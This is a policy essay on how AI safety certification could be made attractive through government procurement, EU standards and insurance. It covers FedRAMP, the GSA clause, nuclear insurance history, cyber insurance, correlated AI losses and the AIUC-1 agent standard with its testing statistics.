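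Cloud marketplaces, where companies buy software through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, could also require certification. They already review products before listing them, and a listing is valuable to a small vendor because customers can often count purchases towards spending they have already committed to the cloud provider. But no large marketplace appears to require an independent AI safety audit, and vendors could avoid such a rule by selling directly. The marketplaces' owners would also have a conflict of interest in applying the rule to the largest AI developers, since Google is one of them and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in others.

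### Selling to the US government

Federal agencies are supposed to use cloud services that have passed a security review called FedRAMP. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, began prioritizing AI chat services. According to GSA (2025), a council of the agencies' chief information officers had "urgently requested" this. FedRAMP offered the selected providers extra help before they applied and let them apply at any time.

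OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform had been authorised at the FedRAMP Moderate level. So a leading developer will accept a government security review to enter a sufficiently attractive market. The review probably cost less than a review of the whole company would have, since it applies to particular products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate versions for this market, which at first lack some of the commercial versions' features. FedRAMP also assesses the security of a cloud service, so a model could pass even if it would help someone build a weapon.

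Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP also struggled to keep up with applications, and that some agencies used uncertified services rather than wait.

Since 19 October 2026, GSA has had a standard clause for government purchases of language models and of products that include one as a material feature. It requires contractors to report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and can suspend use of the model at any time.

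The clause is GSA policy for now. The agency plans a formal rule but has set no date. A note by the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, explains that contractors show they comply by providing documents and statements from their subcontractors. The clause doesn't appear to require an outside audit or a certificate, so it gives the government power over AI companies without giving them a shared safety standard to meet.

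*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require independent safety and security audits when they buy from leading developers, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. It also proposes requiring these developers to show that their insurance explicitly covers AI-related risks. If agencies adopted both requirements, a developer would need both an auditor and an insurer to sell to them.

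### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's official journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard and still sell in Europe, but it has to show compliance in its own way. This resembles hospital accreditation, in that the law sets the conditions for access and following the standard is an easier way to meet them.

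So far AI has only one such standard, EN 18286, which sets out how a company should manage quality when it develops and maintains AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists it as taking legal effect on 14 October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month, reports that the other standards were still in development.

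The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The EU has also postponed the rules, partly because the standards were late. The rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The presumption is worth little to most companies until the rules it would help them meet take effect.

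The presumption of conformity is worth even less to developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption, according to the European Parliament briefing.

The European route may also involve no outside auditor. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own conformity. A scheme's designer could still offer a similar legal presumption to firms that pass an independent audit.

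### How a weak benefit lowers the standard

If a scheme has too few members, its owner can offer a larger benefit or relax the requirements. Relaxing the requirements is usually easier, because somebody else controls the benefit.

The small vendor in the example makes a net gain of $120,000 a year from a standard that costs $150,000 to meet. If a stricter standard cost $400,000, the vendor would lose $130,000 by joining, so it would stay out. A scheme owner who depends on audit fees, or who wants to announce high membership, therefore has a reason to choose the cheaper standard. The vendor's customer asked for the certificate because it couldn't judge the vendor's safety itself, so it might not notice the difference.

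The large developer would not join even if meeting the standard cost nothing, because the audit fee and the expected cost of exposure total $55 million and the gain is $25 million. To recruit this company without a larger benefit, the scheme's owner would have to limit what the auditors could examine. Reducing the expected cost of exposure to $10 million might be enough, as long as meeting the standard also cost less than $10 million. The scheme could then list a famous company, but its certificate would provide very little information.

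After the failed checks of 2019, the Pentagon planned to make many contractors get an outside cybersecurity assessment under a programme called CMMC. In July 2026 it suspended the second phase, due that November, after complaints about the burden on small contractors, according to *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026). *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that contractors would continue to assess themselves, the method that had failed before. Defence contracts are valuable, but for a small firm with only a little defence work they may not cover the cost of an audit, and the Pentagon doesn't want to lose those suppliers.

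Many contractors have continued to pursue certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which most respondents had either obtained the second level of certification or were still working towards it. Redspin sells these assessments, and the firms that answer its surveys may be unusually committed. But some contractors probably expect the requirement to return, or have larger customers who still want the certificate.

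GSA also changed its clause under pressure, loosening some parts and tightening others. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the summer draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" and exempted AI tools that contractors use only internally. But it strengthened the duty to vet subcontractors and expanded its right to suspend a model. Some of the changes may have removed bad rules, so the episode is weaker evidence of a falling standard than CMMC.

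Buyers of advanced AI have limited bargaining power because only a few companies make the best models. United could drop Thai Airways and still offer flights to most of the world, but a government agency that excluded a leading developer might have to use a worse model, and the developer would know that. Mitch and colleagues similarly argue that federal authorisation requirements that put developers off would also limit the government's own access to advanced AI. Several large buyers could make the threat of exclusion more believable by adopting the same requirement, since the developer would lose more by refusing and no single buyer would give up the model while its competitors kept it. Private buyers would need legal advice before agreeing to this, because competition law may treat it as a boycott.

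A scheme can also offer more than one level. FedRAMP has Low, Moderate and High levels, based on how much damage a breach could do, and Alabama's benchmark insurance discounts are largest for Gold roofs. Lower levels let small firms join without weakening the top standard. Mitch and colleagues warn that AI developers may choose the lowest level and stop there, so the higher levels need benefits of their own. In April 2026, FedScoop reported that the AI company xAI was seeking FedRAMP's High level with the backing of the Department of Agriculture, so at least one large developer thought the stricter level was worth the effort.

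## Tie the certificate to insurance, and check that insurers will reward safety

An insurer is a natural gatekeeper, but it cares only about the losses its policy covers. It can protect itself without making anyone safer by raising the premium, lowering the policy limit or excluding the risk. Before relying on insurers, a scheme's designer needs to decide how the certificate will affect the policy and find out whether insurers will treat certified firms differently.

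### Ways to make the tie

The strictest approach is to make certification a condition of cover. NEIL insures only members of INPO, and aviation insurers once threatened to refuse cover to corporate jet operators that didn't use simulators. This works well if a firm can't operate without insurance and can't get it elsewhere. A single insurer in a competitive market rarely has that much power, as Global Aerospace found when the airlines it turned down bought cover from other insurers.

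An insurer can base the premium on the audit score instead of a simple pass or fail, so that a firm that has already passed still gains from improving. But the scores have to predict losses, and a new scheme has no claims history to show that they do.

A rebate returns part of the premium later. USAIG, for example, gives one to business-jet operators after a year without a loss. Insurers can introduce a rebate without changing how they set prices. But a firm can't count on the money when it decides whether to seek certification, and a rebate that depends on making no claims gives it a reason not to report small accidents.

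The last option is to bundle some insurance with the certificate. The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to get organisations to adopt five basic protections, including firewalls, prompt software updates and control over who can use which accounts. A British organisation with a turnover below £20 million that certifies all of its operations can receive £25,000 of cyber insurance with the certificate. This helps a small shop but is almost irrelevant to a company that could lose millions. Every eligible organisation gets the same cover, so the insurance doesn't reward anyone for exceeding the minimum. But the insurer gets a large group of certified customers whose claims it can study.

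### When a discount repays the cost of compliance

Suppose a company spends $120,000 to meet a standard that will last three years, and $30,000 a year on audits. Compliance costs it an average of $70,000 a year. If *K* is the initial cost, *n* the number of years it lasts, *a* the yearly audit cost and *P* the yearly premium, the discount that exactly covers compliance is

*(K/n + a) / P*

With a $200,000 premium, the company needs a 35 percent discount. A 10 percent discount would save it $20,000, less than the audits alone would cost.

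Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of premiums in claims. To show what the insurer can afford, the table uses 60 percent and assumes that meeting the standard prevents a quarter of claims. All the figures except the 40 to 60 percent range are invented.

| Yearly amount (illustrative) | Small policy | Large policy |
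|---|---|---|
| Premium | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Cost of compliance | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Discount the company needs | 35% | 7% |
| Expected claims before compliance | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| Claims prevented | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Largest discount the insurer can fund from them | 15% | 15% |
| Company's result at that discount | $40,000 worse off | $80,000 better off |

The discount alone isn't enough to make the company with the small policy comply, even though its insurer passes on every dollar saved. The standard would have to prevent 58 percent of expected claims to fund a 35 percent discount. The discount on the large policy does make compliance worthwhile, although a company with five times the premium would probably also pay more to comply.

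The calculation leaves out losses that the company would bear itself. If the standard also prevented $50,000 a year of these losses, the first company would gain by complying. More importantly, the calculation leaves out harm that neither the company nor the insurer would pay for. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million saves nothing when a precaution reduces a possible loss from $2 billion to $1 billion. A discount based on the insurer's savings will therefore undervalue the precautions that matter most in a catastrophe.

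Making certification a condition of cover can have a much larger effect than a discount. If the first company needs insurance to keep a contract that earns it $300,000 a year, it will spend the $70,000 even without a discount. A designer who can get only a discount should at least ask for the percentage in writing. In the United States, many insurers have to file their rates with state regulators, so a standard discount often leaves a public record.

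### After Three Mile Island

The best-known tie between a safety body and an insurer followed a nuclear accident. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, while the owner had only $300 million of property insurance.

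A valve had stuck in much the same way in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators diagnosed the problem in time. Nobody shared that experience with other plants, according to the industry newsletter NEI Insight (1999). The industry had eighteen months to learn from it before the accident, not the few weeks that the newsletter reports.

The operators founded INPO in December 1979. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants and typically spend about two weeks at a plant about every two years. They watch people at work, look for weaknesses in training and management, and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades. But at its annual conference for chief executives, its president showed them how each company had done, by name, so an executive with a badly run plant had to face the people whose businesses it was putting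 at risk.

Those people had good reason to worry. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, all operators contribute when an accident at any plant causes more harm than private insurance covers. In 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, which a utility could afford. A second serious accident might have cost them far more by turning the public and regulators against nuclear power. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title describes their position well, presents the industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success and attributes much of that success to a shared morality among operators.

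The operators' own insurer, NEIL, followed in 1980. At first it paid for replacement electricity when an accident shut a plant for a long time, and later it also covered damage to the plants. These are the operator's own losses, while other insurers cover harm to the public. NEIL required policyholders to belong to INPO, and INPO's inspections came to influence its premiums, as did inspections by NEIL's own engineers. A utility that left INPO would have had to find another insurer for a plant worth billions.

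It is hard to tell how much a good grade saves, partly because the grades are private. The sum is probably small compared with the cost of a shutdown. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells $960,000 of electricity a day, so a premium discount of $1 million a year would equal about one day's sales. NEIL's threat to withhold cover probably mattered more than its prices, and embarrassment in front of other chief executives may have mattered more than either.

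Even these pressures sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for several years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism had much more effect after the shutdown. INPO told the company's directors how badly its managers had performed, and the top two executives soon left.

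*Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) likewise treats nuclear insurance as a partnership between the federal government, private insurers and power companies. Copying only the insurance policy would leave out the regulator, which could close a plant, and the small group of companies that shared the consequences of one another's accidents.

### The insurer that was already there

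Nuclear operators had insurance long before NEIL. In the 1950s insurers would not cover the new plants on affordable terms, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act required operators to buy liability insurance and committed the government to covering larger losses. Insurers provided the liability insurance through a pool now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

ANI seems well placed to act as a private regulator. It specialises in one industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and can add a surcharge based on the findings. Trout reports that ANI's ratings of individual plants correlate with the NRC's reports and with an INPO safety index, citing data from Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022).

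There is also some evidence that nuclear insurers judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government-commissioned study from 1975 had estimated one in 20,000. Accident data analysed in 1992 were closer to the insurers' figure. But this evidence is limited, because the 1981 study came out two years after Three Mile Island and the premiums may already have reflected the accident.

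ANI nevertheless gives sceptics a good counterexample. The insurance pool had existed for more than twenty years when Three Mile Island melted down. An insurer with customers across the industry could have spread the warning from Davis-Besse, but the operators at Three Mile Island never got it. The large changes in training and management came after the accident, through INPO and the NRC. So a specialised insurer can inspect plants and price their risk fairly well without changing how people run them.

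One likely reason is that the pool had little to lose compared with everyone else. It paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island, while the cleanup cost about $1 billion. In addition, ANI's investors are insurance companies, whereas NEIL belongs to the utilities, so when NEIL pays for an accident, the other utilities lose money. Those utilities also know a lot about running reactors.

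Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, counts ANI as a success. The disagreement is largely about what success means. ANI has probably done well at setting premiums that match the risk, but there is much less evidence that its surcharges made plants safer.

### Do insurers reduce harm?

The wider dispute is whether ANI or NEIL is the more typical insurer. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often do a regulator's work by gathering information about accidents, setting conditions, inspecting customers and deciding who caused a loss. In one of their examples, most home buyers can't tell whether a house will withstand a storm, and builders press local governments to keep construction rules weak, but insurers grade the rules each locality enforces and lobby for stricter ones.

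A shorter version of the argument, published by the Cato Institute, compares insurers with courts and government agencies. Courts learn only what the two sides choose to show them, and most cases settle. Government agencies can inspect only a small sample of what companies do, and often know less than the companies they regulate. An insurer has money at stake and sees claims from many firms.

Insurers have reasons to reduce their customers' risks, even though those risks create demand for insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Safer customers also let it charge less and win business from competitors, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice. As an example of insurers improving safety, Ben-Shahar and Logue cite American car insurers, which developed crash tests long before the government did and lobbied to make airbags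 compulsory.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such cases are exceptions. They point to insurers that set premiums too low to gain customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or let customers satisfy them with paperwork. They also argue that a deductible shouldn't count as a way insurance promotes safety, because it is simply less insurance.

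Competition explains much of this. If an insurer spends $5 million to find out which safeguards prevent accidents, its competitors can read its requirements and copy them for free. The insurer may also spend money making a customer safer, and the customer may then take its improved record to a cheaper insurer the next year.

Liability insurers may also be tempted to reduce claims without reducing harm, because they pay only for harm that leads to a successful legal claim. Making a claim harder to prove may save them as much money as preventing the accident. Trout cites research which found that employment insurers coached employers mostly on how to avoid being sued, and less on how to make workplaces fairer. An AI insurer could similarly reward a developer for keeping fewer records of dangerous behaviour. A certification standard can guard against this by requiring those records, and the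 scheme's owner should refuse any insurer's request to drop the requirement.

Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be good at it. In Trout's reading of the evidence, most of the clearest successes involve mutual insurers. Research on pollution suggests that the size of the risk also matters. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution did little good and sometimes made matters worse, but insurance against catastrophic spills and leaks seems to have made policyholders more careful.

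People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. Insurers usually just send small firms a form to fill in.

### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurance is the closest test for AI, because it covers a fast-changing software risk and insurers have sold it since the late 1990s. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, treats it as a model to follow. The article says that applicants complete long questionnaires and pay less if they have good safeguards, and that these requirements have improved protection across industry. But it offers no evidence that they prevented attacks.

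Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the record in 2025 for lessons about AI, reached a much less favourable conclusion. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises their findings. Insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their conditions inconsistently. They routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance the criminals. Trout reports that Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden after a breach.

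Cyber insurance was still profitable. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of that year's premiums in claims. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised their prices, and the ratio of claims to premiums later returned to its earlier level. An insurer can thus make money by setting the right average price for thousands of customers, without knowing which of them are careful and while giving careful firms very little reward.

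CSIS concludes that cyber insurers had no reliable way to see inside a customer's systems, no systematic pool of incident data and no common standard that an auditor could check. That seems partly right, but the same paper also says that underwriters' requirements decided what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. Both claims could be true if companies mostly bought the products named on insurers' forms and insurers seldom checked whether those products worked.

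Cyber Essentials suggests that a common standard is not enough either. It gives insurers a cheap, simple check, and certified firms make fewer claims, though they may have been more careful to begin with. But the basic level relies on a self-assessment questionnaire that an assessor reviews, and only the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes hands-on technical tests. No general rule requires British companies to hold either certificate to buy cyber insurance.

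Before choosing an insurer as gatekeeper, a designer should therefore ask how the insurer would treat a customer that failed its audit. If the insurer would renew the policy on the same terms, the certificate isn't affecting its decisions. The designer should also ask whether the insurer will share claims data with the scheme, because without that data nobody will be able to correct a standard that rewards the wrong things.

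### Insurers' retreat from AI

Policies that don't mention AI may cover it by default. A July 2026 industry report led by AIUC estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in this "silent" cover, according to CSIS. A company that already has AI cover at no extra charge has little reason to seek a certificate to get it.

Some insurers have begun to remove cover for AI. In November 2025 it emerged that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Berkley's proposed clause covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

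Verisk's standard AI exclusions became available in January 2026. More than 60 American insurance groups filed to adopt AI exclusions that year, mostly using Verisk's wording. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests, CSIS reports, citing The Information. In July, Verisk confirmed it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, and nobody has published a count of policies that contain the new clauses. Cyber insurers also seem to be taking a different approach. In August, Reuters found that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI (reported in Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*).

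CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, that shows whether eight common types of business policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, the table lists coverage as available for 13, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. These counts overstate how far insurers have retreated from AI risk, because many of the 90 are losses that the policy would rarely cover even if AI weren't involved, such as a patent dispute under property insurance.

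Meanwhile, a small market has appeared for insurance that explicitly covers AI. The insurer CFC added such cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Munich Re agrees on an accuracy or error target with the customer and pays if the AI system performs worse. Beazley asks about a customer's AI governance as a condition of cover, and AIUC requires a certificate. CSIS puts the highest limits on such policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. According to Trout, insurers focus most on a customer's safety at higher limits than these.

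The exclusions could make certification more valuable, because an insurer could exclude AI from its standard policy and restore the cover for certified firms. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to do this, or to charge certified firms less. But if insurers exclude AI for certified firms too, a certificate will have no effect on cover.

### One fault, a thousand claims

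Insurers also have reason to be cautious because many customers could suffer losses at once, a risk that better audits of individual customers can't remove. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, and it can plan for that. Now suppose all the customers rely on the same AI model, and a serious fault in the model would cause them all to suffer the loss in the same year. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

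Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". An insurer could audit each customer, find that all of them supervise their AI systems properly, and still not know how many could fail together.

In a November 2026 report, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen distinguish two ways losses can spread, according to Cueto. With concentration, many firms depend on the same provider, model or data centre, so one failure affects them all. With correlation, firms use different systems that fail in similar ways, perhaps because the systems were trained on similar data. A company that buys from three AI suppliers could therefore still be exposed to the same fault in all three systems.

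The report sorts AI risks into four zones. The first covers limited, well-understood losses, which ordinary insurance can in principle cover. The second covers losses that have a clear cause but could hit many firms at once. The third covers errors that are hard to explain or to blame on anyone, and the fourth covers systemic losses whose causes and size are almost impossible to determine in advance. Risks can move between zones as controls improve or as more firms adopt the technology.

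The evidence for the framework is 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study doesn't estimate how often such losses will happen or how much they will cost. Still, OSFI, Canada's financial regulator, has also published a warning that language models trained on similar data are more likely to fail together.

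Experience with ordinary software is more reassuring. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million devices worldwide. Insured losses were between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in cyber premiums, according to Trout. But many cyber policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes, so this is as much evidence that insurers had limited their exposure as that they had priced the risk well.

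The broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla argue that a shared standard lets underwriters compare customers and price at scale, Asia Insurance Review reports. But if a standard led every firm to use the same safety filter, they would all share its weaknesses. A useful audit would record which models, cloud services and safety tools a firm and its suppliers depend on, so that insurers could add up their exposure to each one. Firms could use this record too, since Zurich recommends that companies map these dependencies.

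### What CSIS would change

CSIS starts from the Geneva Association's 2025 assessment of generative AI against nine criteria for insurability. Generative AI failed three, including the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about its customers. CSIS names the third as the average size of a loss in one part of its paper and as the frequency of losses in another, but the difference matters little for the remedies because insurers lack good data on both.

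Its cheapest proposal is a database of AI incidents at NIST, the US standards agency. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, with some legal protection, as pilots report near misses. A new law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff would make incident reporting compulsory, which seems better for pricing insurance because the firms with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer. A certification scheme could require its members to report incidents as a condition of keeping the certificate, without waiting for Congress.

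CSIS also wants state and federal officials to agree on how broad exclusions should be, map the resulting gaps and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2020. Some insurers would add exclusions in response, but companies would at least know whether they were covered, and those that weren't would have a reason to look for cover.

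CSIS proposes giving insurers better information about their customers by having governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against safety goals. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS paper, so the proposal deserves close scrutiny, but insurers' lack of information is well documented. Participants in a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market said they collected little data on customers' use of AI.

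Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, both leading insurance scholars, think such worries are exaggerated. They argued in May 2026 that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies and that a specialised market would develop, as it did for cyber. They may well be right about the market, but cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and it became profitable without doing much to make its customers more secure.

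CSIS's last proposal is a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses, to be prepared now and introduced in stages. It would follow the pattern of nuclear insurance, in which insurers pay first, the whole industry pays next and the government covers only what remains. The AIUC-led report suggested about $500 million for the insurers' layer and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS says the law would have to define a qualifying event in advance. It cites the drug company Merck, which spent years fighting its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack.

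The promise of a government backstop could make firms less careful, even if no catastrophe ever happened. CSIS ignores this moral hazard when it argues that, if the optimists are right, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never be used. The industry's own layer would reduce the problem, because each developer would have to help pay for the others' accidents. The government could reduce it further by offering the backstop only to certified firms.

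## Set the standard and the test for an AI product

An insurer that wants to reward careful AI companies needs a test to tell them apart from careless ones. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, already ties such a test to an insurance policy. AI agents pursue goals by taking actions, such as issuing refunds or editing code, rather than only writing answers. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that AIUC would offer the standard, audits and liability insurance together.

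The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six areas. They appear in AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect inputs written to trick the agent |
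| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using its tools without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

Six of the 51 requirements call for third-party testing, and most of the others ask for safeguards, policies or records. The requirements comprise 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half optional, according to Limebear in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the certified voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Some of the optional parts seem important, such as letting users stop or redirect the agent and flagging high-risk outputs for human review.

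### From scoping to certificate

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that handles complaints and can issue refunds. The vendor first decides which agent to certify. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from Schellman, the first accredited audit firm, suggests that a company with several agents should usually start with the riskiest. AIUC then looks for gaps between the vendor's practices and the standard, and helps the vendor close them.

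Next, the vendor assembles its evidence. AIUC uses unauthorised refunds as an example in its response. The vendor would show settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, a limit on the number or size of its transactions, and records of every tool use. A rule that a person must approve sensitive payments is optional. A tester then tries to make the agent pay a refund it shouldn't, open restricted data or take decisions outside its job.

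AIUC runs these tests on the system that customers use, which makes it harder for a vendor to submit a specially prepared version. An accredited auditor examines the other evidence, and AIUC reviews everything and issues the certificate. AIUC has an obvious conflict of interest because it helps to prepare the vendor, tests it and certifies it.

Schellman says the process typically takes four to eight weeks, while Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says four to ten in *AIUC-1 Certification*. A vendor that builds on a certified platform can finish quickly. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified an agent built on ElevenLabs in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform start with up to 75 percent of the requirements met. Schellman's guide lists no fees, so a vendor would need a quote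 to work out whether joining pays.

The certificate lasts twelve months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor repeats the full audit every year. This schedule is much tighter than the airlines' 24 months, and probably needs to be, because a vendor can change an agent's behaviour overnight by switching to a new model.

Certified firms include the image-generation company Recraft (2025), ElevenLabs, and the coding platform Lovable. Each announced that it was the first in its line of business to be certified, which suggests the market is still small. None of the three is among the largest developers of general-purpose models.

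### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company to have active insurance based on AIUC-1. The policy covers AI voice agents, which ElevenLabs's customers use for support, sales and scheduling. The agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

ElevenLabs's example of an insurable loss is an agent telling a customer something incorrect. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist, adds data leaks and unauthorised advice. According to this summary, a company picks the three to five risks that worry it most and buys cover for them. Such cover may become more useful as other insurers exclude AI losses. Trout names Armilla, Testudo and Vouch among the firms competing with AIUC to provide it.

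It is less clear who would pay a claim. The interview summary says that traditional insurers carry the risk, and ElevenLabs's announcement refers only to "leading insurers". At its launch AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million from insurers it didn't name, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that certification now came with underwriting from Lloyd's. This narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the insurer, because Lloyd's is a market in which many insurers operate.

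Neither ElevenLabs nor AIUC appears to have published the policy's premium or limit, or any claim made under it. AIUC said in 2025 that prices would reflect how safe a system is, but there is no public example of a vendor paying less because it did better in the tests. For now, the evidence shows only that some insurers will cover certified agents. Lower premiums for vendors with better test scores would be stronger evidence that insurers trust those scores.

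Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data on what goes wrong. AIUC's founders argue that they have a reason to test strictly because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The strength of this argument depends on AIUC's share of each loss. If other insurers cover nearly all of it, AIUC would mainly lose reputation and future business.

ElevenLabs says its technology powers more than three million agents. It is unclear from the company's announcement whether the policy covers an agent whose owner hasn't certified it separately. A customer that relies on the insurance should check, because it can give its own agent too much authority even if the platform has passed every test.

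### How much a few thousand tests can prove

If an agent has a true failure rate of *p* per test, its chance of passing all *n* independent tests is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. That chance falls below 5 percent when *p* is larger than about *3/n*. So an agent that passes all *n* tests has a failure rate below roughly *3/n*, with 95 percent confidence.

With 5,835 tests, the bound is about one failure in 1,945. But if the tests are spread evenly over 14 categories, each category gets about 417, and its bound rises to one in 139. An agent that handled 10,000 conversations a month could then make up to 72 mistakes of a given kind each month, despite a perfect test score. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 for unauthorised payments, a tester would need about 30,000 tests of that kind with no failures.

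These bounds assume that the tests are a random sample of what the agent will face, which they aren't. Most customers don't try to trick an agent, so its everyday failure rate may be much lower than its rate under attack. But an attacker will look for a method the testers missed and, once it works, repeat it thousands of times.

ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but doesn't say how many of them the agents failed. AIUC's list of requirements and controls sets no maximum failure rate. Anyone designing a similar scheme should set a limit for each kind of failure, strict for unauthorised payments and looser for rude replies, and give insurers the actual rates as well as the pass or fail result.

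Random testing is of little use for very rare disasters because nobody can run enough trials to show that a one-in-a-billion event won't happen. For those harms, the auditor also has to examine safeguards and how the company makes decisions.

### Testing behaviour or checking management

The main alternative to testing an agent is to check how the company manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, takes this approach and covers policies, roles, leadership reviews and documentation. A company defines its own management system and audit scope, as Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* explains. The certificate runs on a three-year cycle with a check each year.

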